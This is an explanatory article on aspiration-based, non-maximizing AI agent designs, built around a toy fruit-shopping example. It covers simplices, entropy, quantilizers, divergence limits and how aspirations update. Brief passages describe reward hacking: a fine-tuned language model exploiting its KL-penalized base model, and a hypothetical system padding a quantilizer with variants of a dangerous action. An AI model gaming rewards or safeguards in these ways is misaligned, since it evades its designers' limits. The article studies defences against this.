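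A square with sides of length 1 still fits inside the triangle, but its corner (1.5, 1.5) touches the long side. The agent may therefore buy fruit every day, but doesn't have to. With sides of length 2, an eighth of the square lies outside the triangle. The part inside includes (0,0) and the stretch of the long side from (1,2) to (2,1), so the agent may buy nothing at all or as much fruit as possible.

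An aspiration set that lies partly outside the feasible region is fine in principle. A user who asks for no more than two of each fruit needn't know how many days the shopper has, because the agent works with the part of the set it can achieve. But if a convex set crosses the region's boundary, the achievable part always contains boundary points. If the set only touches the region from outside, like the earlier request for at least three pieces of fruit, the agent has to maximize.

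A satisficer's interval reaches the boundary, so it still permits maximization, even if the interval can later shrink away from the maximum. For example, if apples are the only metric, a request for at least two gives the aspiration set [2, 3]. An upper limit of 2.5 would exclude the maximum, and every point of [2, 2.5] has a depth of at least 1/3 when measured from the centre at 1.5.

More generally, a designer can require a minimum depth by intersecting the user's set with a shrunken copy of the region. The intersection is also a convex polytope, so it is a valid aspiration set unless it is empty. If the user wants at least 2.5 pieces of fruit, the deepest suitable target is (1.25, 1.25), and the designer can require a depth of up to 0.5. If the user wants at least 2.9 pieces, the limit is 0.1. If the required depth exceeds the limit, the designer has to lower either it or the fruit minimum.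 That choice depends on which is more important, which can't be determined from the geometry.

### Reference policies as an inner boundary

In larger problems, the designer may not know where the boundary is and can measure distance from the faces of the reference simplices instead. Dima and colleagues' planner keeps the agent's aspirations inside these simplices throughout the episode, and its guarantee holds if the initial aspiration set overlaps the starting state's simplex.

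Depth is easy to compute in a simplex. Every point e in it is a weighted average of the d + 1 corners, and solving d + 1 linear equations gives the weights. The depth of e, measured from the centre of the simplex, is d + 1 times the smallest weight. Since the simplex lies inside the feasible region, a ray from this centre can't leave the region before it leaves the simplex. The depth of e in the simplex is therefore a lower bound on its depth in the region, measured from the same centre.

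This bound can be very loose. If ten metrics vary independently between 0 and 1, the feasible region is a ten-dimensional cube, and no simplex inside it fills even 0.02% of its volume. The planner therefore has to choose a simplex to suit the requested aspiration set. Dima and colleagues start from a feasible point x in the aspiration set, choose a direction and look for a pure policy whose expected Total lies roughly in that direction from x. They then search on the opposite side of x from the policies found so far, and stop when d + 1 of the expected Totals enclose x. If the directions were random, this would take 2d + 1 policies on average, or five for two metrics. The procedure does not ensure that x is near the middle of the simplex, so a designer who cares about depth has to check it afterwards.

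The corners of the simplex may be extreme. In *Outlook* they come from policies that each maximize some weighted sum of the metrics, so they lie on the true boundary. But the guarantee holds for any memoryless reference policies, including more moderate ones. With a single metric, two moderate policies can also replace the maximizer and the minimizer.

Suppose the shopper has three reference policies, each of which takes a different one of the three actions with probability 0.8 every day and each of the other two with probability 0.1. Their expected Totals are (2.4, 0.3), (0.3, 2.4) and (0.3, 0.3). These points are the corners of the original triangle moved 30% of the way towards (1, 1), so every target in the simplex has a depth of at least 0.3 in the true region.

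The same holds on later days, because the simplex for the remaining days is a shrunken copy of the remaining triangle. On the last morning its corners are (0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.1). The expected purchases that day are the probabilities of buying an apple or a pear, so the shopper must take each of the three actions with a probability of at least 10%. Moderate reference policies can therefore enforce some randomness, which an interior target alone doesn't do, but they don't enforce it every day. With the target (1.4, 0.8), the shopper can still buy an apple on the first day with certainty, because the remaining (0.4, 0.8) lies in the simplex for the last two days.

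The drawback is that the planner can no longer meet some achievable requests. No target in this simplex has more than 2.4 apples, so the planner can't serve a household that needs three, although the shopper could easily buy them.

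## What the room inside the region can be used for

A target away from the boundary leaves the designer many policies to choose from. Researchers in Heitzig's project saw this freedom as the main advantage of aspirations over maximization and supported the claim with an argument about dimensions.

### How many policies fulfil a request

The shopper's memoryless policies form a six-dimensional set, with two free numbers for each day. Only one policy reaches (3,0). To reach (1.5, 1.5), the shopper must buy something every day, which leaves one free number per day. The expected apples must also add up to 1.5, which reduces these three dimensions to two. An interior target imposes only two equations, one for apples and one for pears, so four dimensions remain. If the aspiration set is a square around (1,1), the shopper only has to satisfy inequalities, so the set of policies that fulfil it has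 all six dimensions.

Heitzig made the argument for the case of a single metric. The policies that maximize it usually form a set of much lower dimension than the set of all policies. Requiring an exact expected Total removes only one dimension, and requiring the expected Total to lie in an interval removes none. His group prefers intervals because a policy that hits an exact value is still special, possibly in a dangerous way.

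A set of policies can have full dimension and still be small. Suppose we draw the shopper's policy uniformly at random. The chance that its expected number of apples is between 0.75 and 1.25 is 44%, but the chance that it is between 2.5 and 3 is only 1 in 5,760. Both intervals are half an apple wide, and both leave a six-dimensional set of policies. The dimension argument therefore separates exact maximization from everything else, but it doesn't separate requests near the boundary from requests far inside it.

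The designer also needs a rule for choosing from the set, because without one the planner may return a policy that randomizes in only two states.

### Spreading choices as widely as the target allows

One such rule is to take the most random policy that reaches the target. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by counts of its features, such as miles on each type of road and number of left turns. These counts play the same role as a Total. Many distributions over routes match the drivers' average counts, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires".

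For a distribution P over plans h, the entropy is −Σ P(h) log P(h). It is highest when all plans are equally likely and zero when one plan is certain. Here a plan is a complete sequence of actions, such as an apple, a pear and then nothing. To maximize the entropy while keeping the expected Total at e, one adds a multiplier for each constraint and sets the derivative with respect to every P(h) to zero. The result is

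P(h) = exp(θ·τ(h)) / Z,

where τ(h) is the Total of the plan, θ contains one weight for each metric, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Plans with the same Total are equally likely. The formula is exact if actions have certain results, as they do for the shopper. When results are random, the exact distribution is generally intractable, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the randomness had little effect on behaviour.

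The shopper's Total is a sum over days, so under the formula the shopper chooses independently each day with the same probabilities. The probabilities of an apple, a pear and nothing are proportional to exp(θ₁), exp(θ₂) and 1. For the target (1.4, 1.4), the weights θ₁ and θ₂ are both log 7, or about 1.95, and the daily probabilities are 7/15, 7/15 and 1/15. This is the full-support policy from the earlier construction, so that policy happens to be the most random one for its target.

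In the next table, the target moves from the centre towards the apple corner. The remaining probability is always split equally between a pear and nothing, so the weight on pears stays at zero. The weight on apples is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an apple to the probability of a pear.

| Target | Daily chance of an apple | Weight on apples | Entropy of the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
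| (1, 1) | 1/3 | 0 | 4.75 bits |
| (2.7, 0.15) | 0.9 | 2.89 | 1.71 bits |
| (2.97, 0.015) | 0.99 | 5.29 | 0.27 bits |
| (3, 0) | 1 | no finite value | 0 bits |

A target has finite weights exactly when it lies in the interior. Finite weights give every plan a positive probability (full support), which puts the policy's expected Total in the interior. The converse, that every interior target has suitable finite weights, is a general property of exponential families, the class of distributions with this exponential form. *Graphical Models, Exponential Families, and Variational Inference* (Wainwright and Jordan, 2008) gives the standard account. The weights are unique unless some combination of the metrics is constant, as happened when the user added money spent as a metric alongside apples and pears. As the target approaches the boundary, the weights grow without limit. From the second row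 of the table to the third, the depth falls tenfold and the weight on apples rises by 2.4.

SatisfIA's working hypothesis against maximization doesn't exclude constrained entropy maximization, because entropy is a function of the policy and not of the world. The project mentioned this kind of maximization as something it might allow.

But a soft maximizer has the same formula. The Boltzmann-rational shopper, who bought apples on 98.7% of days, has the weights (5,0), and no policy with the same expected Total is more random. At a shallow target, even the most random policy is nearly a maximizer, so maximizing entropy can't make up for poor placement. Maximizing entropy is more useful at a deep target, because it excludes the sparse policies and the lotteries among maximizers.

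The entropy must be measured over whole plans. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one that randomizes separately at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same destination, and two of them share their first road. A driver who picks at random at each junction has a 50% chance of taking the separate route and a 25% chance of taking each of the other two. Under the maximum-entropy distribution, all three routes have the same probability. A designer who just adds noise to every decision would therefore favour plans with fewer forks.

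### Limiting how much more likely any plan becomes

A designer may care more about how much damage the agent could do than about how widely it spreads its choices. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers to limit that damage, as described in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the AI safety institute where she worked. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10% as measured by the base distribution. Its expected damage is then at most ten times that of the base distribution, or at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%.

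The proof takes one line and applies to any policy. Let P₀(h) be the probability of plan h under the base policy, P(h) its probability under the agent's policy, and R the largest value of P(h)/P₀(h). For every cost c(h) ≥ 0,

Σ P(h)·c(h) ≤ R · Σ P₀(h)·c(h).

If the agent is at most R times as likely as the base policy to choose any given plan, its expected cost is at most R times that of the base policy. This holds even if the cost is unknown and not among the metrics. No smaller factor works for all costs, because a cost that arises only from the plan with the largest probability ratio rises exactly R-fold. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q has R = 1/q. If actions have random results, the ratio is between the probabilities of complete histories, and the transition probabilities cancel.

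*When to use quantilization*, a forum post, restates Taylor's other results in terms of this ratio. For any limit on R, no strategy achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential problems. A memoryless policy is again enough there, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

An aspiration-based agent doesn't rank plans by utility, but its designer can still ask how small R can be for a given target. Suppose the shopper's base policy chooses uniformly at random, so each of the 27 plans has probability 1/27. Only one plan leads to (3,0), so that target requires R = 27. Seven plans include at least two apples. If the agent picks one of these at random, its expected Total is (15/7, 3/7) and R = 27/7, or about 3.9. A quantilizer with apples as its utility would do the same if it picked from the top 7/27.

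The target (2.5, 0.25) lies between these two, at a depth of 1/4. Only one plan can yield three apples, so an average of 2.5 requires that plan to have a probability of at least 1/2. This makes 13.5 the smallest possible R, but many policies that reach the target have a higher R.

| Policy with expected Total (2.5, 0.25) | R | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Three apples half the time, otherwise a random plan with two apples | 13.5 | 2.29 bits |
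| Apples on the first two days, a random choice on the third | 13.5 | 1.50 bits |
| The same independent choice every day | 15.6 | 2.45 bits |
| Three apples with probability 3/4, otherwise the base policy | 20.5 | 1.93 bits |
| A lottery over three apples, three pears and nothing | 22.5 | 0.82 bits |

On the third day, the policy in the second row buys an apple with probability 1/2, and a pear or nothing with probability 1/4 each. It has the lowest possible R, although its first two purchases are certain. The policy in the third row has the maximum entropy, but its R is somewhat above the minimum. Minimizing R is therefore different from maximizing entropy. A designer who mainly wants the guarantee about costs but also likes variety would pick the first row.

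Depth gives an upper limit on the smallest R. The base policy can have weight δ at a target of depth δ, as in the fourth row, so the shopper can always achieve an R of 27 − 26δ. This limit can be far above the smallest R. For (15/7, 3/7), which has depth 3/7, the limit is 15.9, while the smallest R is 3.9.

A target doesn't have to be deep inside the region to have a low R, either. The target (1.5, 1.5) lies on the boundary, but the agent can reach it by picking at random from the eight plans without an idle day. Its R is 27/8, or about 3.4, which is lower than for the interior target (15/7, 3/7). Over three days, uniformly random choice produces such a plan quite often, and R is high mainly at the corners.

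Over thirty days, the target (25, 2.5) has the same depth in the larger triangle as (2.5, 0.25) had in the smaller one, but it requires an R of about 37 million, because someone who chooses at random every day hardly ever ends up with close to 25 apples. The resulting guarantee, that no cost will rise more than 37-million-fold, is of very little use.

The base policy is the main reason R is large. Suppose the base shopper instead has habits. It draws its three daily probabilities at random at the start of the month, with all combinations equally likely, and keeps them all month. Its expected Total is still (10, 10), the centre of the triangle, but all 496 possible Totals are now equally likely. The smallest R for (25, 2.5) falls to 12.4, although the target and its depth haven't changed. For long tasks, a base policy that resembles the habits of real shoppers may therefore do more to keep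 R low than any reasonable change of the target.

Another weakness of uniform choice is that it depends on how the designer lists the actions. If two stalls sell the same apples and the list includes both, a random shopper buys an apple every other day on average, and R for three apples falls from 27 to 8. A reader of *Explained simply*, a forum introduction to quantilizers, similarly worries that a clever system might generate thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action, which would then make up a large part of the top 10%. The reply is that the quantilizer should sample from a base learned to approximate what trusted people do. Splitting an action into variants then doesn't raise its total probability.

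MIRI's announcement warns that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and do badly in repeated games. A daily ratio of 2.5 compounds to 15.6 over three days and to more than 800 billion over thirty. The guarantee also covers only costs. *When to use quantilization* shows that if the effects the designer left out can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, no strategy except imitating the base distribution has a guaranteed minimum, since a quantilizer might avoid the ordinary actions that do a lot of good. It seems reasonable to assume that most of the neglected effects are costs when the task is an errand in a shop, but this is much less obvious for a system with wide influence.

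### The free candidate action

Dima and colleagues instead use the room to favour an action chosen by any rule the designer likes. At each step, their planner uses this rule to pick one candidate, a₀, from all available actions. It also picks d + 1 directional candidates, one for each corner of the reference simplex. Each of these must have feasible expected Totals on the segment between the centre of the current aspiration set and the candidate's corner. Every candidate receives an action-aspiration, a copy of the current aspiration set shifted and if necessary shrunk until it is feasible for that action. The planner then solves a linear programme for the probabilities p₀, …, p_{d+1} that make the mixture fulfil the aspiration with p₀ as large as possible.

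p₀ is the probability that the agent actually takes the freely chosen action. With a single metric, if that action would leave the expected Total too low, the agent mixes it with a directional candidate that would leave it too high.

If the target remains feasible after the free action, no other action has to compensate for it and p₀ = 1. Suppose the shopper's reference policies are always buying apples, always buying pears and always doing nothing. With the target (1, 1), p₀ is 1 on the first morning whichever action the rule selects. With (1.4, 1.4), p₀ is 1 for buying an apple or a pear but 0 for doing nothing. After an idle day, the shopper can no longer reach the target's total of 2.8 pieces of fruit, and the directional candidates aim at the target itself, so none overshoots it enough to compensate. This planner therefore never starts with an idle day, although a full-support policy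 for the same target exists.

An action leaves a point target feasible on the first morning if the target involves at least one expected day of that action. With three days, only the centre satisfies this for all three actions. With thirty days, every target with a depth of at least 0.1 does, and these targets cover most of the triangle. Interior placement therefore gives the free rule complete control at the start of a long task, but much less at the start of a short one. Even in a long task, this control doesn't last. If the remaining aspiration on the last morning is (0.4, 0.4), p₀ is 0.4 for an apple, 0.4 for a pear and 0.2 for nothing, which are the probabilities the target requires. Shrinking wider aspiration sets from one step to the next can increase p₀.

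### Choosing by secondary criteria

The free rule could simply be random choice, but Heitzig doubts that this is enough. The harmful ways to fulfil a request may not be rare, and a random draw would then pick one too often. He prefers explicit safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest scoring each action a on several criteria g_j, with lower scores being better, and choosing it with a probability proportional to

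exp(−β · Σ α_j·g_j(a)).

In this softmin rule, the α_j determine how much each criterion counts, and β determines how strongly the scores affect the choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the agent settles on the action with the lowest score.

Some of the criteria concern performance, such as a low variance of the Total, which would make single episodes more predictable. If the world model is imperfect, the agent could also favour actions from which it expects to learn something. The safety criteria include the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or if it malfunctioned. Formally, it is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. One can compute it backwards from the end:

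H(s,a) = Σ T(s,a)(s′) · (−log T(s,a)(s′) + H(s′)), summed over successor states s′

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s,a)), summed over actions a,

with H = 0 in terminal states. If every action has a certain and distinct result, H is the logarithm of the number of possible futures.

Suppose the shopper could spend its first morning fetching the key to the shop's storeroom, which would give it ten possible actions instead of three on each of the next two days, and so 100 possible futures instead of nine. If this is the only criterion, the shopper fetches the key 9% as often as it takes any one ordinary action when β = 1, and 0.07% as often when β = 3. The score depends on what the key makes possible, whether or not the shopper plans to use the storeroom. The aspiration for apples and pears can't express this concern.

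Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these criteria, because that would bring back the kind of optimization the design is meant to avoid. Heitzig's group had seen this go wrong in a toy problem. An agent was supposed to come home with fourteen apples after a week, and it could harvest or eat up to six each day. To keep it from extreme actions, the group first scored each action by how far the resulting aspiration would lie from the middle of what was still feasible. An agent that minimized this score harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then did nothing for the rest of the week. The group then scored the size of each day's harvest instead. An agent that minimized this second score did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and had to harvest the maximum on each of the last two. When the agent minimized the sum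 of both scores, it still harvested six apples on the first day.

The group mainly blamed these scores' failure to account for later actions. Farsighted criteria such as the disordering potential avoid that flaw, but a designer can overlook other things, which makes a combined safety score another misspecified objective. A softmin rule with a moderate β limits the damage because no single action is chosen every time. To choose β, the group proposed fixing in advance the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions.

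### Staying close to a default policy

Another of Dima and colleagues' criteria is deviation from a default policy π⁰, perhaps one the agent learned by watching people. They measure it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P(h)/P₀(h)) over the agent's own plans. The planner scores each action before the probability of taking it is determined, so it uses a rough estimate such as 1/(d+2). The current step then contributes the logarithm of the ratio of this estimate to π⁰(s)(a).

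The softmin rule matters here too. Suppose the household buys an apple on half of its days, a pear on a quarter, and nothing on the remaining quarter. If the score covers only the current step, strict minimization selects the household's most common action, so the agent buys an apple every day. The household does that in only one three-day period out of eight. With β = 1, the softmin rule reproduces the household's probabilities exactly. *When to use quantilization* makes the same point about agents that maximize utility plus a bonus for actions that are likely under the base distribution. These agents tend to settle on one fixed action, and if that action does great hidden harm, nothing limits the loss.

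The KL divergence is also a weaker safeguard than R, because it is an average and R is a maximum. For example, an agent might choose uniformly at random in 99% of thirty-day episodes and buy an apple every day in the remaining 1%. Its KL divergence from the uniform policy is only about 0.27, but it has made one plan two trillion times as likely. If that plan does serious harm, such as ruining the shop's apple supply, the risk rises from practically zero to one in a hundred.

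*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies this problem in the training of language models. If the error in a reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extremely high values falls off slowly, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model without being any more useful than that model. The problem disappears if the reward is bounded or has light tails.

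Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α = log(Σ P(h)^α · P₀(h)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

D_α never decreases as α rises, and it approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and log R as α goes to infinity. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on D_α also limits how far the expected reward can rise. The best policy within such a limit drops every outcome whose reward r is below some threshold t and multiplies the base probability of the others by a factor proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)). For very large α, the exponent is close to zero, so all outcomes above the threshold get nearly the same factor and the policy is almost a quantilizer. With the KL divergence, the factor is exponential in the reward, as in the maximum-entropy policy.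 A designer can therefore choose α according to how much rare disasters matter.

None of these measures helps if the default policy is a poor copy of the people it should imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful learner must give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a household buys fruit every day, but the imitator has seen only a few days and gives a 5% probability to a day without buying any. An agent that buys no fruit on 5% of days matches the imitator perfectly, yet its divergence from the household is infinite.

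In their formal model, once something simple but unprecedented happens, some policy with nearly maximal utility stays within a modest KL divergence of the imitator, however safely the people it imitates behaved. More training data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. When they fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty, it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory, but no practical version existed for them to test.

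## How the aspiration moves and shrinks during an episode

An agent acts one step at a time, so after every step it needs a new aspiration for the rest of the episode. When the agent arrives in a state, it holds an aspiration set that Dima and colleagues call its state-aspiration. After it chooses an action, but before it sees the result, it holds an action-aspiration. The designer places only the first state-aspiration, and the planner's rules produce all the others. Those rules can move a central target to the boundary in a single step.

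### One metric: clip, mix and rescale

With a single metric, the feasible regions are intervals. Let V₋(s) and V₊(s) be the smallest and largest expected Totals achievable from state s, and Q₋(s,a) and Q₊(s,a) the same after action a. For a point target e, Heitzig's group proposed this procedure:

1. For each action, clip e to the action's interval. If the interval contains e, the action-aspiration is e itself. Otherwise it is the nearer end of the interval.
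2. Pick an under-achieving action, whose aspiration e₁ is at most e, and an over-achieving action, whose aspiration e₂ is at least e.
3. Take the over-achieving action with probability (e − e₁)/(e₂ − e₁) and the under-achieving one otherwise. If e₁ = e₂, any probability will do.
4. Compute the relative position λ of the chosen action's aspiration in that action's interval, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. In the new state s′, adopt the target V₋(s′) + λ·(V₊(s′) − V₋(s′)).

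Step 3 makes the two action-aspirations average to e. Step 4 works because each end of an action's interval is the average, over the possible next states, of the Delta plus the corresponding end of the new interval. Points at the same relative position therefore average to the action-aspiration. Working backwards from the end of the episode shows that the expected Total is exactly e.

The group illustrates the procedure with a trip to an apple market. The agent starts at home, where it can stay, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always succeeds. Public transport arrives in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the agent home empty-handed. At the market, the agent buys one or two packs of three apples. The feasible interval at home is [0, 6], and the aspiration is 2.5 apples.

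| Action | Feasible expected apples | Aspiration after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. It then walks with probability 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6. Each action-aspiration lies at an end of its interval. If the agent walks, it must buy the minimum of one pack, and if it stays at home, it has nothing left to decide. The agent is therefore minimizing after one step, even though the original target had a depth of 5/6, measured from the midpoint 3.

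The bus avoids this. Its interval, from 2 to 4, contains 2.5, so the agent can take the bus with certainty. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that interval, so on arrival at the market the new target is a quarter of the way up from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The agent then buys the second pack with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market only two times in three, it still brings home 2.5 apples on average. The depth at the market is 1/2.

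A slightly higher aspiration of 3.5 is feasible after walking and after taking the bus. The target at the market is still 3.5 on foot, but it is 5.25 by bus, because the return when the bus is punctual has to offset the lower return when it is late.

Rescaling in step 4 preserves the target's relative position, and therefore its depth, whatever the outcome, as long as the new interval has nonzero width. The target's depth changes only when the agent chooses an action. A rule that favours actions whose intervals contain the current target well away from the endpoints therefore does more to keep later targets moderate than the position of the first target does.

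### Steady depth or a steady Total

The agent could also rescale in step 1 instead of clipping. Each action-aspiration would then have the same relative position in the action's interval as the target has in the state's interval, so depth would never change. However, Total would be less predictable.

Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. On the first day, the target is in the middle of the feasible interval [0, 2]. If the agent buys nothing, the interval becomes [0, 1] and its rescaled aspiration is 0.5. If it buys an apple, the interval becomes [1, 2] and the aspiration is 1.5. The agent tosses a coin to choose. On the second day, it needs half an apple on average in either case, so it tosses a coin again. It ends up with zero, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

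With clipping, the aspiration stays at 1 for both actions on the first day. If the agent buys an apple that day, it needs none on the second day; otherwise it must buy one. It always ends up with exactly one apple, but its second-day target is always at an end of the interval.

One can compare such rules by tracking a running forecast of the Total, which is the sum of the Deltas received so far and the current target. It starts at the requested value and ends at the actual Total. If a rule keeps the guarantee, the forecast's expected change is zero at every step, whatever has happened before, and the variance of the Total is the sum of the expected squared changes. In the two-day example, rescaling changes the forecast by half an apple each day, which gives a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while clipping leaves the forecast unchanged and gives a variance of 0.

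The difference grows with time. Over thirty days with a target of fifteen apples, rescaling amounts to tossing a coin every day, so the total has a standard deviation of 2.7 apples, while clipping still yields exactly fifteen. Heitzig's group chose clipping for this reason, although it thought rescaling protected better against extreme actions.

### Making up for bad luck

Rescaling to the new state always keeps the target feasible, but it doesn't necessarily adjust the target for luck. Suppose that only apples count for the shopper, who has three days, and each attempt to buy one succeeds with probability 0.8. The feasible interval is [0, 2.4], and the target is 1.2. If the shopper tries to buy an apple on the first day, the action's interval is [0.8, 2.4], and the target lies a quarter of the way up. With two days left, the interval is [0, 1.6], so the new target is 0.4, whether or not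 the shopper got the apple. The forecast total therefore rises to 1.4 after a success and drops to 0.4 after a failure.

The natural alternative is to subtract the reward already received from the target. The remaining target is then 0.2 after a success and 1.2 after a failure. Both are feasible, and the forecast stays at 1.2, so the shopper makes up for the failed attempt by trying harder later.

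In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) calls this subtraction a hard update and shows how it can break the guarantee. In his example the target is 10, and the first step brings either 15 or 1 with equal probability. After receiving 15, the agent would have to lose 5, but it can't. After receiving 1, it collects another 9. Its total is therefore either 15 or 10, which averages 12.5. To average 10, it would have to end with a total of 5 after receiving 1, but the hard update doesn't pass information between the two cases.

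Subtraction keeps the guarantee if the remaining target is feasible after every possible outcome. When the shopper tries to buy an apple with n days left, counting the current day, the target must be at least 1 in case the attempt succeeds and at most 0.8·(n−1) in case it fails.

| Days left | Feasible interval | Targets that allow full correction | Share of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 to 24 | 1 to 23.2 | 93% |
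| 10 | 0 to 8 | 1 to 7.2 | 78% |
| 4 | 0 to 3.2 | 1 to 2.4 | 44% |
| 3 | 0 to 2.4 | 1 to 1.6 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 to 1.6 | none | 0% |

The shopper therefore has room for correction only when its aspiration is away from the ends of the interval, and that room shrinks to nothing as the episode runs out. With thirty days left, one apple is a small part of what the shopper can still buy, but with one day left, it is more than the shopper can expect to buy. At the upper end there is never any room, because the shopper already has to try for an apple every day, however lucky it has been.

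Partial correction can last a little longer. Subtraction and rescaling both produce targets with the right average, so any fixed mixture of the two does too. With two days left and a target of 1, rescaling gives 0.2 after either outcome, while subtraction gives 0 after a success and an impossible 1 after a failure. The shopper can go three quarters of the way from rescaling to subtraction, which gives targets of 0.05 after a success and 0.8 after a failure. The target of 0.8 is at the top of the shopper's interval, so after a failure it must try for an apple on the last day. Correction thus makes the Total more predictable by using up depth.

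The planner of Dima and colleagues moves the centre of its aspiration set by a form of rescaling, so it wouldn't compensate for the failed purchase either. Their general scheme would allow compensation, since it requires only that the probability-weighted average of the new aspirations, with the Deltas added, lie within the action-aspiration.

### Moving a whole set

An aspiration interval gives the agent more choice than a single value. Suppose the request at the apple market is for 2 to 3 apples instead of exactly 2.5. Each action-aspiration is now the closest interval to [2, 3] that is feasible for the action and as wide as possible, up to the original width. For walking this is [3, 4], and for staying at home it is the single point 0. If the agent mixes the two actions so that their midpoints average to 2.5, it walks with probability 5/7. The expected Total is then between 2.14 and 2.86,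 within the request. At the market, the agent may aim for anything from 3 to 4 apples, so the aspiration itself no longer forces it to buy the minimum.

The procedure never makes an action-aspiration wider than the state-aspiration. Otherwise, the mixture could extend beyond the state-aspiration even if its midpoint were correct.

With several metrics, the set can also change shape. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* proposes shifting a copy of the set towards a corner of the reference simplex and cutting off whatever lies outside the action's simplex. Once the agent knows the new state, it transforms the remaining set with the linear map that sends the corners of the action's simplex to the corresponding corners of the new state's simplex. This directly generalizes rescaling an interval.

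Dima and colleagues call this linear map the tracing map. They found that it works for a single point but not, in general, for a set. The simplices of different successor states can be stretched or slanted differently, so the point of the aspiration set that ends up furthest east after one outcome may not be the one that ends up furthest east after another. If the agent could aim for the easternmost point after each outcome, its average would lie further east than anything in the action-aspiration. With one metric this can't happen, because an interval has only one upper end.

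Their solution is to apply the map only to an anchor point e, the average of the set's corners, and to carry the rest of the set along without distorting it. If ρ(e) is the image of the anchor in the new state's simplex, the new state-aspiration is

E(s′) = ρ(e) + r·(E_a − e),

where E_a is the action-aspiration and r is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the result fits into the simplex. If r is 1 after every outcome, the shifted copies all have the same shape, and their average is E_a again because E_a is convex. If some of the copies are smaller, the average is a subset of E_a, so the guarantee still holds. The planner needs to compute the new set only for the state that actually occurs.

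The tracing map preserves the weights with which the corners of the simplex combine to give e, so the anchor's depth in the reference simplex is the same before and after the outcome, just as with one metric. The set around the anchor can shrink relative to the original request but not grow. r is at most 1 even if the agent enters a state with a much larger feasible region.

When every action has only one possible result, as in the standard shopping example, the tracing map only subtracts the Delta. A shopper with the action-aspiration (1.4, 1.4) who buys an apple is left with (0.4, 1.4). In this case, the aspiration shrinks only when the agent chooses its action.

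The supplement to the paper describes clipping as an alternative to shrinking when there are several metrics. The planner shifts the set and keeps the part that lies inside the simplex, which preserves more of the set than shrinking does. But each cut can add up to d + 1 new faces, and the number of corners may grow very quickly. Dima and colleagues therefore expect clipping to take longer, although they haven't formally studied its running time. A set that only shrinks keeps its shape, so an aspiration that starts as a simplex remains one or shrinks to a point. The computation needed to carry such a set to the next state grows with the third power of the number of metrics. The computation needed to choose an action is proportional to the number of actions and to the fourth power of the number of metrics.

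### How fast the set should shrink

A large aspiration set keeps more behaviours acceptable in later steps. But it can restrict the current choice, because a large copy of the set has to move further to fit into an action's simplex, and the other candidate actions have to compensate for the move.

Suppose the shopper's aspiration is a square centred on (1, 1) with sides of length 0.5, the free rule selects doing nothing on the first morning, and the directional candidates are the actions of the three reference policies (always an apple, always a pear, always nothing). After an idle day, the shopper can buy at most two pieces of fruit, so the centre of this action's copy of the square has to move to (0.75, 0.75). The centre moves to (1.25, 0.875) for buying an apple and to (0.875, 1.25) for buying a pear. All three copies are full size, so their mixture fits into the original square only if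 the moves cancel exactly. The shopper therefore follows the free rule with probability only 1/5 and buys an apple or a pear with probability 2/5 each.

If the planner first halves the sides of the square, the shopper gains freedom on the first day but loses some later. The copy for doing nothing then fits inside the original square, and the probability of the free action rises to 1. But the square left for the next two days has only a quarter of the area, and one of its corners already touches the long side of the smaller triangle.

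To spread this cost over the episode, Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that limits the size of the copies. With T steps left and d metrics, the shrink factor may be at most

r_max = (1 − 1/T)^(1/d).

Scaling a d-dimensional set by this factor multiplies its volume by the d-th power of the factor, so each step leaves at most the fraction 1 − 1/T of the current volume. With five steps left, the volume falls to 4/5 of its initial value, then to 3/5, 2/5, 1/5 and finally 0, when the aspiration is a single point. For the square above, with three days left, the schedule reduces the sides to 82% of their length and raises the probability of the free action from 20% to 38%.

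The schedule is linear in volume, but the freedom to choose an action depends on the set's width, which behaves very differently from volume when there are many metrics.

| Volume left | 4/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width left with two metrics | 89% | 77% | 63% | 45% | 0% |
| Width left with ten metrics | 98% | 95% | 91% | 85% | 0% |

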